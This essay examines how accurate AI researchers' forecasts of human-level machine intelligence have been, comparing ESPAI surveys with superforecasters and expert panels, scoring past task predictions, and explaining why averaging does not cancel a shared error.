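Machine-learning researchers learn within days whether an experiment has worked and within months whether a conference will accept the paper, but nobody will know for decades whether a forecast of HLMI by 2047 was right. Researchers therefore get no practice at making such forecasts well. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so at least half had not been there long enough to check even a ten-year forecast of their own. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, which limits the influence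 of enthusiasts but also means that most of the answers came from people who had never been particularly interested in the question.

Timing also depends on investment, chip prices and government policy, and publishing papers gives no special insight into any of them. Respondents themselves seem to think such things matter. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of various inputs, respondents attributed the largest loss to a slower fall in the cost of computing. (Many answered 0% or 100%, so some had probably misunderstood the question.)

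Some respondents also had trouble with probabilities. About 200 of 2,752 gave at least one set of chances that fell as the deadline moved later, which is like giving a task a 30% chance of being feasible within 10 years but a 20% chance within 20. AI Impacts discarded those answers.

The best-known general case against expert prediction is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over about two decades he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules for extending trends, and specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-read outsiders. Technology is a different subject, but *Forecasting AI Progress*, which presents forecasts from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, cites Tetlock's later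 work and calls forecasting AI extremely difficult, especially over longer periods.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined a collection of AI predictions going back to the 1950s. More than a third of the dated predictions put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. The 2023 survey's estimate of 24 years fits that pattern, but the earlier rounds' estimates of 45 and 37 years do not. Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which would have been a serious objection to surveying experts at all. Grace found in 2016 that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet, and they agreed that the finding was wrong.

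AI Impacts accepts that its respondents are not forecasting experts, but Grace and colleagues rank them "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses". In its FAQ, AI Impacts adds that there is no alternative to guessing. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology already relies on some view of the future, and the considered guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones.

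Officials do need a forecast to make decisions, but it doesn't have to come from AI researchers. They could also ask professional forecasters or economists, or extend past trends. Whether they should prefer researchers' forecasts depends on how those forecasts compare with the alternatives.

### Experts against skilled forecasters

The natural alternative to asking AI researchers is to ask superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, usually without special knowledge of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, 38 of which now have known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions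 in their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, neither group beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

On AI, the experts did better, but both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
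|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results are closer to one test than to four, because all of them followed from language models improving faster than people expected. The climate questions also suggest that the experts' lead on AI came from optimism about technology rather than better judgment. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters on those questions too, but progress was slow and they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.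 Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more.

Few of the tournament's experts specialised in AI. Only nine specialists gave a date for advanced AI, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Their median was 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so "expert" is a broader category here than in ESPAI. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2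 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A reader pointed out beneath the post that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

The next miss came in spring 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected over eight months.

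Panelists in the same survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

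Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median panelist in each group gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the experts' 50% conditional chance for 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then. Experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so their unconditional chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers. The panel's experts therefore expect AGI later than the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI, who gave 2047 for machines that also do physical work and cost less than people. Some of the difference may arise because the panel counts AGI as having arrived only once most panelists agree that it has.

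Superforecasters' median date was 14 years later than the AI specialists' in 2022 but three years earlier than the experts' in 2026, so their forecasts do not suggest that forecasting skill leads to a much later date. The definitions and the people changed between the two exercises, so the shift is only suggestive, but it was the superforecasters who moved towards the researchers' view.

In October 2026, Todd scored a wider set of forecasts covering the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. Superforecasters underestimated revenue as well as benchmark results. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet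 have large effects on GDP or employment.

Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd judges that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. They can see unreleased models and their companies' spending plans, which academic researchers usually cannot, but they also have products to sell. If that access explains their better record, the under-representation of industry researchers among ESPAI respondents is a loss out of proportion to their numbers. However, Todd chose which forecasts to score, and any period of fast progress will favour whoever expected the most progress.

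### The record of the survey's own task forecasts

ESPAI's narrower tasks allow a direct test of its respondents. Levermore (2023) scored the task forecasts from the 2016 round and judged that researchers had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened. His measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

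The researchers scored 0.21. Someone who gave a 54% chance to everything that later happened and 46% to everything that did not would score the same, so the forecasts contained some information but not much. When Levermore lengthened all the expected waits by a factor of 1.5, the score worsened to 0.26, and when he shortened them by the same factor, it worsened to 0.29. This suggests the 2016 forecasts were not strongly biased toward early or late dates. His judgments about which milestones had happened were partly subjective, and changing two of them had moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

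The outcomes since then look less balanced:

| Task | Survey | Date with a 50% chance | When AI could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | 2026 | by 2023 |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model from a one-sentence request | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | by 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 |
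| The same mathematical task | 2024 | about 2054 (median estimate) | September 2026 |

The essay and fine-tuning forecasts were good, off by about three years at most. The mathematics forecast was off by more than two decades, and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after researchers gave the later of the two dates. They also got the order of events wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve such a problem. Since AI solved one in 2026, that gap would have required an AI bestseller around 2006.

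Other forecasters were also surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) puts the median expert's chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem at only 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more for 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

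Scoring forecasts before their dates have passed makes them look too cautious. In 2026, a forecast that AI will first do a task in 2030 can be shown to be too late, if AI has already done it, but can't yet be shown to be too early. Levermore avoided this problem by using the probability researchers had given to AI doing each task by one fixed date. The table above and the panel's misses are both subject to this bias.

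Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast dates for 15 of 18 tasks moved later. Some probably moved because researchers in 2016 made the opposite error and expected too much, and others only because respondents had to name a date in the future. If researchers in 2016 expected AI to manage a task by 2021 and it did so in 2020, the date in the 2023 survey would still be later than the original one.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared mistake

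Respondents disagree so widely that most must be far from the truth, but AI Impacts' best hope is that the aggregate forecast may be much better than the individual ones. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, citing James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*. The tournament partly supports this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

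Averaging works when people's errors are unrelated, so that those who guess too early offset those who guess too late. An error that everyone shares survives. If each forecast is typically off by σ years, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n forecasts is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose σ is 20 years. With independent errors, ρ is zero, and the average of 1,714 forecasts would typically be off by only half a year. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be off by 11 years. Extra respondents then hardly help, since the error is about 12 years with ten people, 11.1 with a hundred and 11.0 with 1,714. (AI Impacts averages probabilities instead of dates, but a shared error survives that too.)

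The 0.3 correlation is an assumption, though some correlation is inevitable among people who read the same papers, attend the same conferences and saw ChatGPT appear in the same month. The 17-year gap between respondents given probabilities and those given years is firmer evidence that errors are correlated. At least one group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI must be off by eight and a half years or more. With more than 800 people in each group, the two dates would have been within a year or two of each other if individual errors had been independent and typically 20 years.

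A shared error also does not show up in the survey data. It shifts every answer in the same direction, so it does not widen the spread between them, and the confidence interval around the aggregate curve does not reflect it.

### What the misses imply for the date of HLMI

Most of the scored errors in forecasting AI capabilities since 2022 were underestimates of progress. If researchers assumed the same pace of progress when they answered the HLMI question, their date is probably too late, at least for work that people do on a computer.

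This doesn't show how much too late the HLMI forecast is, because the errors do not carry over in proportion. In 2023 researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve an open mathematical problem, and it took about three. If the 24-year forecast for HLMI had shrunk by the same ratio, machines would have outperformed people at every task by the middle of 2026, which they had not. The date of HLMI depends on the slowest task, which may well be a physical one. Respondents thought AI was more than ten years from wiring a new house, and a proof about fluid flow is little evidence of whether they were right. Solving the mathematical problem removed one obstacle that could have delayed HLMI until the 2050s, but it doesn't show when the others will be overcome.

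A good record on short-range forecasts doesn't show whose HLMI date to believe either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts about 2025 from 421 volunteers, mostly early in their careers. Half of them expected HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, too high on a programming one, and about half the actual figure for leading AI companies' revenue.

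Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades on HLMI, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks reveal about real work. In the 2022 tournament, too, participants' short-range accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risks. A more direct test will come in 2030. Tournament participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.
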